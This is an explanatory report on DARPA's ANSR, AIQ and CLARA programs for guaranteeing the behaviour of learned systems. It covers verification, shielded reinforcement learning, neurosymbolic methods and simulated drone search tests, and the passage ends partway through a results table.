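# DARPA's programs for guarantees about learned systems since 2020: ANSR, AI Quantified and CLARA

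## What are these programs, and what would count as a guarantee?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is a research agency of the US military. Since 2022 it has opened three programs to seek guarantees about AI systems whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. Two of them, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR, 2022) and Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA, 2026), fund new kinds of system that combine neural networks with explicit logic. The third, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ, 2024), funds mathematics for predicting what models can and cannot do, without redesigning them.

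The US government created DARPA after the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, and the agency's budget for fiscal year 2026 was $4.322 billion. Its program managers are specialists who each define a program around a technical problem. The agency publishes a solicitation with the program's goals, schedule and metrics, and universities, companies and institutes compete for the work. The winners, called performers, work in phases of a year or more that end in evaluations, and their results against the metrics can determine whether funding continues. Most of the work is divided into numbered technical areas (TAs), which, among other things, separates the testers from the builders. According to DARPA's announcement *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), eight organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University and Vanderbilt University, design ANSR's algorithms, and four of them also work on assurance.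 The company Systems & Technology Research develops the use cases, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tests what all the others produce.

### Networks, rules and specifications

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and produces numbers that stand for a label, a steering angle or the next word of a text. A training procedure sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the desired output on one example after another and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A network inside a larger machine is called a learned component. It may recognise a pedestrian better than any program a person could write, but it has no line of code for "pedestrian" that an engineer could read and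 correct.

In symbolic reasoning, people write facts and rules in a formal language and a program derives what follows from them. "If an obstacle lies on the path and is closer than the braking distance, brake" is such a rule. DARPA's 2022 program solicitation, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, says that engineers can reuse and combine the parts of these older systems and analyse them with formal tools. It also says that rules cope badly with noisy sensor data and that a rule set is often incomplete when something unexpected happens. Its example is Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense, which had reached tens of millions of rules and was still inadequate for many real tasks. A neurosymbolic, or hybrid, system combines symbolic reasoning with machine learning in the hope that each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

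Any guarantee needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For example, "while taxiing, the nose wheel never strays more than 1.5 metres from the centreline" can be checked against a recording or a mathematical model, whereas "taxi safely" is too vague to check. Good specifications are hard to write. If a specification only forbids collisions, for instance, a vehicle that never moves satisfies it.

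The other difficulty that runs through all three programs is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those it encounters in use. For example, a runway detector that learned from daylight photographs may have to work at dusk. A system's generalization is how well its performance on familiar examples carries over to new ones. Even a small shift can matter. In *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), its announcement of AIQ, DARPA pointed out that rewording a question, or just changing the order of its words, could draw a completely different answer from a chatbot. A good score on a list of questions is therefore weak evidence of how a system will do on the next question, and even weaker evidence of how it will do on a real task.

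### Proofs, statistical bounds and assurance cases

People who work on this use the word "guarantee" to mean a proof, a statistical bound or an assurance case, and each rests on different assumptions.

A proof shows that a specification holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. For example, it might show that a network will still label a photograph "runway" after any change of at most 2% in the brightness of each pixel. There are far too many such altered photographs to test one by one, so verification tools reason about whole sets at once.

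Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative ("off") and otherwise pass the input on unchanged ("on"). Once a tool fixes which units are off and which are on, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, and the tool can check a property by checking whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution. For example, a toy network might have a single unit that outputs max(0, 2x − 1). To prove that the output never exceeds 1 for any x between 0 and 1, a verifier checks two cases. Up to x = 0.5, the unit is off and the output is 0. Above 0.5, the output is 2x − 1, which rises to 1 at x = 1, so the property holds for the whole range. With n units there can be up to 2ⁿ such cases. Good tools skip most of them, but this growth is a large part of why proofs about big networks take so much computation.

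For the proof to be useful in practice, the mathematical description has to match the machine in use, the specification has to capture what people care about, and the real input has to lie inside the set the proof covers. A proof about small changes in brightness, for example, does not cover a photograph taken in fog.

A statistical bound allows failures but limits their frequency, and it holds with a stated probability. For example, if 3,000 random test runs produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n. This assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the situations in which the system will be used. The assumption fails if that distribution shifts or if an adversary searches for inputs that cause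 failures. Even when the assumption holds, the bound only limits the average failure rate. A system that makes a million decisions at a failure rate of 0.1% fails about a thousand times, and the bound doesn't identify which decisions will fail.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers split a top claim into smaller claims until each one has evidence to support it. For example, the claim that an aircraft is acceptably safe to taxi at a particular airfield might rest on tests showing that it detects obstacles and a proof that it stops when the camera fails. Proofs and statistical bounds can both serve as evidence, so an assurance case can cover a whole vehicle, whereas a proof covers one component. But an assurance case depends on people to identify every serious hazard, to judge whether the evidence is sound,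 and to check that the smaller claims together establish the top one. The argument can look complete even if they missed a hazard.

### What Assured Autonomy delivered, and what it left open

DARPA had already tried to supply such guarantees for vehicles with learned components in its Assured Autonomy program. Existing safety standards mostly assumed a human operator and a system that stops changing once it is in service. The program's description, *Assured Autonomy*, instead set a goal of "continual assurance", in which engineers establish safety provisionally at design time, then keep monitoring and updating that judgement as the system and its surroundings change.

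The program produced verification tools, run-time monitors and a framework for assurance cases. Many of the tools are public. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists a verifier that turns questions about a network into constraint problems like the toy one above, and a theorem prover that combines proofs made in advance with a monitor that runs while the vehicle operates. It also lists software for managing assurance cases and a tool called Revel, which protects a learned controller during training. When the controller proposes an action that could lead to an unsafe state, a verified fallback called a shield takes over.

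Research teams tried the methods on real machines in the program's first phase, which lasted 18 months. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three of these trials:

- On a small test aircraft, teams working with Boeing had the system detect an obstacle while taxiing and steer around it. When something obscured the camera, the system stopped the aircraft until it could safely go on.
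- HRL Laboratories fitted a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle, with learned components that had computer-checked proofs of safety. A monitor measured how far the vehicle was departing from the mathematical model behind those proofs, which amounts to a running check on the proofs' main assumption.
- With Northrop Grumman, teams from Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania had an undersea vehicle inspect seafloor infrastructure without a prior map, in significantly less time and with less energy than before.

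These trials show that the mechanisms can work on physical machines, but not how reliably, since DARPA gave neither failure rates nor the number of runs. The program manager, Sandeep Neema, said at the time that important work remained before any of it was ready for real-world deployment.

Much of the safety in these demonstrations came from run-time assurance. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a monitor that watches the learned component for unsafe or unexpected behaviour and switches to a safe alternative when it detects any. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and treat the network as a black box, an attractive approach that also led to problems.

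When DARPA made its case for ANSR in June 2022, it named two gaps that Assured Autonomy had left. One was that the new tools had become good at finding defects in learned components, but the only remedy was retraining, which is not guaranteed to remove a defect. Suppose a verifier finds forty images in which a network misses an obstacle, and an engineer adds them to the training data and retrains the network. Training lowers the average error on the training examples, but it doesn't guarantee correct results on similar images outside the training data, and the retrained network may fail on cases it used to handle. Any proof about the old network also no longer applies. If the component had been a written rule, the engineer could have found the faulty condition and changed it.

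The other gap DARPA identified concerned the fallbacks. They keep the vehicle safe, but if the learned component is brittle, they take over so often that the vehicle never finishes its job. Suppose a monitor triggers a fallback on 1% of decisions, independently, and a mission takes 200 decisions. The chance of completing the mission without an interruption is then 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A more precise monitor would reduce the false alarms but not the correct ones.

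It is hard to judge how large these gaps were in practice. DARPA was arguing for a new program, and it supported its point about fallbacks with reasoning, not a count of how often they had spoiled a mission. Both points are still logically sound, and together they explain why the agency moved from guarding learned components to changing how people build them.

### The three programs

ANSR is based on the hypothesis that a component that can take in background knowledge and reason with it will generalize better, and so need intervention less often, and that verifiers will be able to analyse its symbolic part. DARPA asked for an assurance case rather than a proof about everything such a system might do. It also asked for a map of the "assured region", the set of situations in which the system has been shown to meet its specification, and an estimate of the risk outside that region.

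AIQ arose because, by 2024, the military wanted to use large language models and other generative systems, which performers could not redesign from the ground up. The solicitation, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (DARPA, 2024), stated that no method existed for guaranteeing what such systems can do, or when and why a capability fails to appear. It asked for mathematical results about generalization, which other teams would check by experiment, and set a target of predictions within 5% of the measured value. Such a guarantee is closest to a statistical bound, although the solicitation also allows proofs about what a model can never do.

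With CLARA, DARPA returned to building the guarantee into the system. On the program's web page, *CLARA*, DARPA criticises the industry habit of adding a reasoning tool to a finished language model, and asks for tightly integrated systems whose answers come with logical proofs that people can follow and computers can produce in reasonable time. Such a proof shows that a conclusion follows from the system's rules and facts, but not that those rules and facts are true of the world.

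| | ANSR | AIQ | CLARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | 1 June 2022 | 4 June 2024 | 10 February 2026 |
| Timetable | Planned start 5 January 2023; three phases, 48 months | Planned start 15 January 2025; two phases, 36 months | Proposals due 17 April 2026 |
| Managers | Sandeep Neema, then Alvaro Velasquez (by September 2023) | Patrick Shafto | Benjamin Grosof |
| Purpose | Trustworthy autonomous systems that combine learning and symbolic reasoning | Predicting the capabilities and limits of generative models | Tight, reusable combinations of learning and automated reasoning |
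| Guarantee sought | Assurance case, assured region, estimate of remaining risk | Mathematical results on generalization, checked by experiment | Logical proofs that people can follow |
| Known money | $9.62M, $14M, $19M and $4M for fiscal years 2023 to 2026 | One award of $1.77M | No total known |

The ANSR figures are second-hand, from Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War*, an article in which the defence analyst Vincent Carchidi cites DARPA's budget justification of June 2025. The amount for 2026 was therefore an estimate made before that fiscal year began. Carchidi attributed the drop to $4 million to a reshuffling of budget lines and, probably, to the program's approaching end, which fits a 48-month schedule that began in January 2023. The four figures add up to $46.62 million, and even the largest is under half a percent of what DARPA received for 2026. The research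 institute SRI, one of the performers, gives its own share as $5.4 million in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. SRI also holds the AIQ award in the table, $1,768,725 in May 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) on SAM Daily, a listing of federal contract notices. The AIQ program's total can't be inferred from that single contract.

ANSR and AIQ both began in DARPA's Information Innovation Office (I2O). DARPA's current list of technical offices no longer includes I2O but has an Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), reviving the name of an earlier office. Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for AI, Autonomy, and Machine Learning R&D (DICE Project)* (2026) lists an IPTO solicitation posted on 11 June 2026, so the new name was in use by then. IPTO appears to have taken over I2O's work, since its general call for proposals, DARPA's *Information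 Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide*, still mentions "I2O solicitations" and lists assured AI among the office's aims. CLARA belongs to the Defense Sciences Office, and Grosof's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026) gives its budget code as 6.1, the Pentagon's category for basic research.

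## How does the neurosymbolic program, ANSR, combine learning and reasoning?

In the 2022 solicitation for ANSR, DARPA hypothesized that several limitations of machine learning, including poor handling of distribution shift, arise because networks cannot take in background knowledge and because they treat each set of data as unrelated to the others. Real observations are often correlated because the same mechanism produces them. Suppose a drone's camera shows a van driving behind a building and then, two seconds later, an empty street. A classifier that handles each frame separately loses track of the van, but a system with a street map and a rule that vehicles don't vanish can infer that the van is behind the building and work out where it might reappear.

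The point about correlation applies less to networks that process video or text in sequence, since these learn relations between successive inputs. But they learn those relations from training data, so the relations are unreliable where data is sparse. Another reason DARPA did not wait for bigger models to solve the problem is that military users often have little training data and limited access to large computing centres.

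### A loop between learning and symbolic search

DARPA sketched a version of training that fits a network to data and also searches for a symbolic description of the same data. Suppose the data comes from test flights in which a drone stops in about 2 m from a speed of 4 m/s, 4.5 m from 6 m/s and 8 m from 8 m/s, with some variation due to wind. The loop would then run as follows:

1. The training procedure updates the network's weights to fit the recorded stops more closely.
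2. A search program looks for a combination of symbolic primitives that reproduces the data. Primitives are building blocks from the domain, such as equations or small program components. Here the search might find that stopping distance equals v²/8, where v is the speed.
3. The system combines this formula with the network and recalculates the objective, which is the score that training tries to improve. If the formula already explains most of the stopping distance, the network only has to learn the remainder, such as the effect of wind.
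4. The cycle repeats until it reaches a fixed point, where the symbolic description stops changing and the combination scores as well as it can.

The formula would help outside the range of the data. At 12 m/s it gives 18 m, whereas a network trained only on speeds up to 8 m/s might give almost any distance. An engineer can also check the formula against the laws of physics.

DARPA called this procedure "notional" and let applicants propose others. It leaves some hard problems open. Ten primitives already allow 100 million sequences of length eight, and a useful description of a city street would be much longer. The description can also be wrong even after the loop reaches a fixed point. If every test flight carried the same light load, the loop could settle on a formula that is wrong for a heavier one.

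DARPA wanted the trained system, when in use, to go back and forth between the neural and symbolic representations until it reaches an answer that fits both. Suppose a network rates an object on a road as 60% likely to be a boat and 35% likely to be a truck. A rule that boats don't travel on roads would count against "boat", and the system could then re-examine the image for features of a truck. This hybrid inference corrects the network if the object is a truck with an odd outline. If the object is a boat on a trailer, the rule introduces an error the network alone would not have made.

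ANSR's two successive program managers, Velasquez and Bhatt, later returned to the idea with colleagues in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (2025). They describe a cycle that translates a neural representation into symbols, reasons with them, and projects the result back into the network. They argue that networks need so much data and so many weights partly because training has to cross sharply uneven regions of the space it searches. If symbolic reasoning could get training across those regions, small networks might be enough for the smooth ones. They present this as a vision for future systems, so the evidence for it has to come from narrower methods.

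### A verified shield that improves during training

DARPA cited two such methods as grounds for confidence. One was Revel, the tool from the Assured Autonomy collection that protects a controller while it trains. Anderson, Verma and colleagues developed it in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) for reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. The system learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. Some trials are normally unsafe, which is a serious problem on a physical machine. Revel is meant to keep every policy safe throughout training.

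Its policy h combines a neural network f, a symbolic shield g and a set of safe states φ:

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise.

P#(s, a) is a worst-case model of the world that gives the set of all states that could follow if the system takes action a in state s. The monitor allows the network's proposed action only if every state in that set lies inside φ, and otherwise the shield acts.

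For this to work, φ must be an inductive invariant. It must contain every starting state and no unsafe state, and a system that is in φ and follows the shield must stay in φ even in the worst case. The system then remains safe because it starts in φ, and at each step either the monitor has checked that the network's action keeps it there or the system follows the shield, which has been proved to keep it there.

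None of this requires a proof about the network, because the monitor needs only the action that the network proposes in the current state. This matters during training, when every update to the weights would invalidate such a proof. Anderson and colleagues report that state-of-the-art tools could not verify even one network from their benchmarks within half an hour.

To illustrate the check, suppose a drone is 9 m from a wall and flying towards it at 8 m/s. The drone can brake at 4 m/s² and chooses an action every 0.1 s. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 4) metres, which is 8 m at its current speed. Let φ contain every state in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance, and let the shield brake as hard as possible. Each metre travelled under full braking shortens both distances by a metre, so braking never takes the drone out of φ.

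If the network proposes coasting, the drone will be 8.2 m from the wall after 0.1 s and will still need 8 m to stop, so the monitor allows it. If the network proposes accelerating at 4 m/s², the drone will be 8.18 m away, moving at 8.4 m/s, and will need 8.82 m to stop, so the monitor rejects the action and the shield brakes.

Now suppose that a heavy payload reduces the real braking to 3 m/s². Stopping from 8 m/s then takes 10.7 m, so the drone is already too close at 9 m, yet the monitor still allows coasting. If the drone coasts for one step and then brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 3.8 m/s. The proof is valid, but it relies on the false assumption that the drone can brake at 4 m/s². Engineers could put 3 m/s² into the worst-case model, and the shield would intervene at 10.7 m. For a drone that can brake at 4 m/s², that is 2.7 m earlier than necessary. Pessimistic models therefore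 again cause the frequent interruptions that DARPA had criticised in fallbacks.

### How Revel updates the shield

Earlier shielding systems fixed the monitor and the shield before training began, so a cautious first design limited everything the system could learn afterwards. Revel starts from a shield that a person has written, and then improves it in a repeated cycle:

- **Lifting.** A network learns to imitate the current shield, and Revel joins the two into a combined policy. (Velasquez and colleagues use "lifting" for the opposite direction, from network to symbols.)
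- **Gradient update.** Ordinary training adjusts the network to lower its cost, for example the time it takes to reach a goal. The network may become unsafe on its own, but the shield and φ have not changed, so the combined policy remains safe.
- **Projection.** Revel looks for a new shield that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible and that a verifier can still prove safe. It also computes a new φ to go with it.

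The projection is feasible because the shields have a simple form. Each one divides the possible states into regions and applies a linear rule in each region, so the action is a weighted sum of quantities such as speed and distance. To make a shield more flexible, Revel splits a region in two and fits a separate rule on each side. While fitting a rule, it keeps the weights within a range for which the verifier has proved every rule safe.

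The verifier uses abstract interpretation, which tracks ranges of values instead of individual states. For example, it might calculate where a drone could end up if its speed is between 7 and 8 m/s and its distance from the wall is between 9 and 10 m. The resulting range includes every state the drone can reach and may include some it can't. The verifier therefore won't accept a shield that is unsafe under the worst-case model, but it may reject a safe one.

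Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten control problems, including a pendulum, adaptive cruise control, obstacle avoidance and car racing. They compared it with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with an added penalty for safety violations; CPO, an algorithm for safer exploration; and a version of Revel that kept its original shield throughout.

DDPG and CPO each violated the safety requirement on eight of the ten problems. On the pendulum, DDPG averaged 92 violations per training run and CPO averaged 9,906. On car racing, DDPG averaged 4,956 and CPO 22. Revel's proofs rule out such violations as long as the worst-case model is correct. Revel gave up little performance in return. It matched or beat DDPG on seven problems, and it beat CPO on four and did slightly worse than CPO on two. It also beat the version with a fixed shield on four problems, two of them by a wide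 margin. In the cruise control test, the DDPG and CPO cars hit the car in front. The fixed-shield car slowed down earliest, and Revel's car closed the gap faster than the fixed-shield car without crashing.

The main drawback was computing time. On eight of the ten problems, Revel spent an average of 87% of its training time finding shields. On the slowest of these, an obstacle-avoidance problem, shield updates took about 7.7 hours and network updates took 72 minutes. On the other two, the pendulum and cruise control, finding shields took only 8% and 5% of the time because the safety requirements were simpler. All ten problems are small compared with flying a drone through a city, so computing time may be a problem at that scale.

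Anderson and colleagues also proved a bound on how good the shields become. Under simplifying assumptions, the average cost of the shields over T cycles exceeds the cost of the best symbolic policy by an amount of the order of

σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ.

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, ε the error in projection and β the bias from sampling. L measures how abruptly the gradient of the cost can change, and ζ is an upper limit on the probability that the shield takes over. More cycles shrink only the 1/T part. The ζ term appears because the network's proposal has no effect when the shield acts, so the system learns nothing useful about the network from that step. Frequent interventions therefore harm learning as well as the mission. The bound assumes, among other things, that the cost is convex, which means roughly that any local minimum is also the global minimum. That is a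 strong condition, so the bound is more useful for explaining what affects learning than for predicting how a real controller will perform.

DARPA described this work as showing that a hybrid policy could generalize well and remain free of crashes in an unknown environment, which is more than the proof supports. Anderson and colleagues built a worst-case model by hand for each of the ten problems, and they named the fixed model as a limitation. The proof covers an environment that is new to the network only if that environment behaves within the model's limits. Revel is good evidence that a symbolic part can make verification practical during training, but it is weaker evidence for ANSR's larger hypothesis because its symbols describe only what the controller should do, and a person had to supply the knowledge of how the world behaves.

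### Correcting a network with a model of the scene

The other precedent is closer to that hypothesis. *3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) used a model of three-dimensional scenes to correct DenseFusion, a neural network that estimates the position and orientation of objects. The system starts from the network's estimate and tries alternatives. For each one, it calculates what a depth camera would record and compares this with the real image, favouring the estimates that explain the image best. The model also includes the background knowledge that objects often rest flat on one another, and the system infers when this applies.

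On real images of 21 household objects, the correction helped most with objects on which DenseFusion did poorly. DenseFusion alone placed a bowl to within half a centimetre in 50% of the images, and the combined system did so in 93%. For a large clamp, the figures were 25% and 68%. These gains are in line with DARPA's statement that accuracy rose by 30–40% in several cases. But the correction made the results worse for three objects, including a coffee can (from 84% to 74%), and with a tolerance of 2 cm the two methods were nearly equal. The combined system was also about 20 times slower, which would be a serious drawback on a moving drone, and it does not prove that its estimates are correct.

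### The kinds of integration that teams chose

Neither precedent was an ANSR project. Revel predates the program, and DARPA's Machine Common Sense program paid for part of 3DP3. The eight algorithm teams that DARPA announced in 2023 were told to explore diverse architectures, so ANSR has no single method.

One way to sort these architectures is by which part helps the other. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Velasquez co-wrote, uses three classes. In "learning for reasoning", a network picks out the important symbols from raw data, so a symbolic program has fewer possibilities to search. In "reasoning for learning", a symbolic system supplies knowledge and the network makes the final decision. In "learning-reasoning", the two alternate, as they do in Revel's training cycle.

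Work at the University of California, Berkeley, one of the eight teams, is an example of reasoning for learning. In *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) give a network its goal as finite automata, which are diagrams of stages with rules for moving between them. The automaton for "photograph the bridge, then return to base, and never enter the restricted zone" has one stage before the photograph, one after it, one for success and one for failure. A target location alone could not express the order of the tasks, and an instruction in English can be ambiguous.

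Every path through such an automaton is a series of tasks of the form "reach this while avoiding that". The researchers therefore train a second network in advance, on automata built from such tasks, to turn an automaton into a list of numbers called an embedding. The policy network receives the embedding together with its observations, and a user can set a new goal while the system is running. Several automata can also apply at once, and the system must then satisfy them all.

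The automaton makes the specification exact, so a program can check whether a flight met the goal, but it doesn't ensure that the network will meet that goal. A follow-up, *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), proves that such policies are "probably approximately correct" learnable, meaning that enough data yields a nearly optimal policy with high probability. It also gives a method for learning provably correct embeddings. These results concern what training can achieve and don't show that a particular trained drone will stay out of the restricted zone. Berkeley's participation in ANSR doesn't establish that the program paid for either piece of work.

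*HYDRA* (2024), which presents a method from Monash University in Australia, acknowledges partial sponsorship from ANSR under award FA8750-23-2-1016. HYDRA answers questions about images in several steps, and is one of the systems that alternate between learned and symbolic parts. A language model proposes possible instructions, such as "find the people in the picture". A small controller trained by reinforcement learning chooses how to proceed, and a language model turns the chosen instructions into program code. The results of running the code go back to the controller, which can change its plan if a step has gone wrong. The code is the symbolic part, and a person can read it to see how the system reached its answer. But HYDRA depends on feedback and experience for its reliability and has no verified shield to catch a bad step, so it is much further from a guarantee than Revel is.

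SRI also used ANSR funding to develop TrinityNS, a framework that combines large pre-trained models, generative models that handle several kinds of data, and logic programming, in which a program derives conclusions from written facts and rules. The project description lists these components but includes no results.

The overview by Velasquez and colleagues describes two further kinds of integration, though it does not attribute the examples to ANSR. One builds known laws into a network. An engineer can train the network with a penalty for predictions that break a physical law, or write the law into the network's structure. PhysORD, which predicts the motion of off-road vehicles, has conservation laws built into its structure. It matched the best existing method with 1% of the training data, 0.1% of the training time and 96.9% fewer weights. Related methods apply logical rules to the output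 of language models.

The other kind extracts symbols from a trained network. If each of n internal units is either on or off, together they have 2ⁿ possible patterns. A program can treat each pattern as a symbol, record which patterns follow which, and build a finite automaton that imitates the network. Verification tools can analyse the automaton much more easily than the network, but what they prove applies to the network only to the extent that the automaton imitates it accurately.

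PhysORD strongly supports the claim that background knowledge can replace data, at least where people already know the equations. Much of what drones were meant to do in ANSR, such as recognising what people in a street are doing, has no such equations. The best-known objection to the whole approach is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge. Velasquez and colleagues reply with the example of AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. It began by learning from 987,000 games by strong human players, and a version without that start did significantly worse, though they concede that longer training might have closed the gap. The example also supports ANSR less than it seems to, because recorded games are data. It shows that human experience is valuable, but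 nobody had to write that experience down as rules for AlphaStar to use it.

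## How did ANSR's systems perform in drone search tests?

DARPA gave every ANSR team the same guiding task, in which a drone surveys a dense, busy part of a city without human help and works out who and what is there. Soldiers now do this by going forward themselves or by flying a drone by remote control and watching its video. They have to tell enemies from bystanders, understand what people are doing, decide where to look next, and keep the drone safe and hard to spot. In the ANSR mission, a soldier only marks the area of interest, and the drone does this work itself. It produces a "common operating picture", a regularly updated map of friendly, hostile and neutral people and vehicles, along with safe and dangerous routes.

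In the solicitation, DARPA added that the drone would carry a payload for "effects", the military's word for action against a target, and that a human supervisor would control its use. DARPA therefore wanted strong guarantees that the drone would avoid collisions and complete its mission. The published tests are much more modest, and in most of them a drone looks for particular cars in a simulated suburb.

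### Phases, teams and targets

DARPA planned three phases:

- **Phase 1 (18 months).** Teams build prototypes and try out parts of the mission separately in simulation. One set of experiments tests how safely the drone manoeuvres when it has perfect information about its surroundings. Another tests how well it understands a scene while a person guides the flight. A third provides both kinds of help and tests the picture the drone builds.
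- **Phase 2 (15 months).** Teams join these parts into a complete mission in which the drone perceives, decides and flies by itself.
- **Phase 3 (15 months).** The drone flies live exercises at military sites, and soldiers give feedback.

With the planned start of 5 January 2023, the phases would end in July 2024, October 2025 and January 2027.

DARPA chose eight algorithm teams: the University of California campuses at Los Angeles and Berkeley, the University of Central Florida, Carnegie Mellon, Vanderbilt, Monash, SRI and Collins Aerospace. Four of them, Berkeley, Vanderbilt, SRI and Collins, also work on assurance. The program's tester, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, also acts as a "red team", deliberately looking for situations in which a system fails or a safety claim is false.

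The solicitation set two numerical targets. One was a tenfold improvement over current baselines, both for single components and for whole missions. DARPA projected that existing machine learning, with a moderate amount of training data, would recognise 60% of objects correctly. Accuracy can't rise tenfold from 60%, so for accuracy the target only makes sense as a tenfold cut in errors, which would mean recognising 96% of objects correctly.

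The other target was to lose less than 5% of performance under "semantic variations", which change what is in a scene or how it moves. For example, a test might replace parked cars with moving vans. A system that finds 80% of its targets in familiar scenes would have to find more than 76% in altered scenes, or more than 75% if DARPA meant percentage points.

### The HAMERITT test environment

Systems & Technology Research (STR), which develops ANSR's use cases, worked with Microsoft to build HAMERITT (Hybrid AI Mission Environment for Rapid Training and Testing), a simulation framework for these tests. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) explains that existing drone simulators lacked the symbolic context that a hybrid system needs. HAMERITT supplies this context as well as camera images, depth measurements and the drone's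 position. STR's short announcement, *HAMERITT*, lists search and rescue, emergency management and law enforcement among the possible uses of such drones.

When a user requests a random scenario, the software generates two files. The mission file describes the targets, where they are likely to be, and any restrictions on the flight. The simulation file sets the weather, the drone's sensors, any disturbances, and the starting positions and paths of everything that moves.

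A mission might be to find a red sedan with a white garage to its right. The description uses a small set of relations, such as "next to", "on top of" and "in front of", so a program can combine them with the camera images. The mission file can divide the search area into quarters and give the probability that each one contains the target. The drone may leave the search area but must never enter a "keep-out zone".

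The designers can set time limits on both kinds of area to make missions harder. For example, they can close a street to the drone exactly when a target car is driving along it, so the drone has to catch the car somewhere else. In some missions the drone searches an area, and in others a route. There are also short scenes for practising pursuit, including one in which two pedestrians chase a red car, which then drives off.

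The simulator can add snow, rain, dust, fog, wind, foliage and camera noise, and change the time of day. Trees and buildings hide parts of the scene. Even light snow can obscure a car's colour, which matters when colour is part of the description.

For the interim Phase 1 evaluation, HAMERITT generated more than 9,000 variations of area and route searches in a suburban neighbourhood, and teams used the framework to train and test their systems. The framework tested perception and manoeuvring separately. To test perception, the simulator flew the drone along a safe path certain to bring the targets into view. To test manoeuvring, it reported a target's true location as soon as the target appeared in a camera's frame.

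Testing the two halves separately makes it easier to find which one is at fault, but harder to see failures caused by their interaction. In a complete mission, a detector may miss a car because the planner chose a bad angle, and the planner may then leave the area because the detector found nothing. Keno and colleagues give no scores for any team. They planned to connect the two halves, move to a denser city, add tasks such as following and avoiding, and simulate flight more accurately before the live tests.

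### NEUSIS, a complete search system

*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) had already connected perception and planning. The team at Monash University built the system with the same ANSR award that supported HYDRA, and tested it in HAMERITT's 500-by-500-metre neighbourhood. The drone had five minutes to find cars that fitted descriptions such as "red SUV". The cars came in two types and eight colours, and some missions included decoys that matched a description but stood outside the search area. A report counted as correct if it placed the target within 5 metres of its true position.

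NEUSIS has three parts:

- **Perception.** The team adapted HYDRA to three dimensions. The programs it generates can now call on tools to find cars, outline them, classify their colour and type, track them between images and calculate their positions. The system stores these programs and reuses them for similar missions.
- **World model.** This is an explicit record of where things are and how certain the system is about them. It rejects impossible detections, such as a car inside a wall or high above the ground, and combines repeated sightings of the same car. It reports a target only when the probability of a match is high enough.
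- **Planning.** A constraint solver decides which areas to visit, in what order and for how long, according to their size, their distance and the chance of finding a target there. A path-finding algorithm then plots a route around obstacles and keep-out zones, and a simple search procedure covers each area.

The baseline combined YOLO-World, a neural network that detects objects from text descriptions, with Fields2Cover, a planner for agricultural vehicles that sweeps back and forth across an area. According to Cai and colleagues, both were originally selected for the ANSR program. The team then replaced the baseline's parts with its own in various combinations:

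| Planner | Perception | World model | Targets found | F1 of final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields2Cover | YOLO-World | No | 29.6% | 4.4% |
| NEUSIS | YOLO-World | No | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Fields2Cover | NEUSIS | No | 36.2% | 24.4% |
| Fields2Cover | NEUSIS | Yes | 36.3% | 30.6% |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | No | 40.3% | 41.3% |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | Yes | 61.8% | 52.1% |

The F1 score combines precision P, the share of reports that are correct, with recall R, the share of targets that the reports include. It equals 2PR/(P + R), so a system can't get a high score by reporting every car it sees. The "targets found" column is a looser measure, because a target counts if just one report about it is right, however many others are wrong. It therefore overstates how well YOLO-World did, since YOLO-World produced many false reports.

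The complete system found about twice as many targets as the baseline. It took an average of 135 seconds to find a fourth target, compared with 256 for the baseline, although these averages exclude targets that a system never found. Its final report, the closest thing in the tests to a common operating picture, had a precision of 60% and a recall of 48%, so a soldier who relied on it would have a wrong or incomplete picture of most missions.

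### How much did the symbolic parts contribute?

The answer depends on which score one looks at. In a separate set of tests, Cai and colleagues started with a simple version of their perception system, which had an F1 of 5.4% for its final report, and added improvements one at a time:

| Addition | Gain in F1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Locating a car from all its visible points instead of the centre of its bounding box | 19.9 |
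| Newer vision models | 5.5 |
| Classifiers trained on the colours and types of car | 10.5 |
| World model | 8.0 |
| Tracking cars between images | 2.8 |

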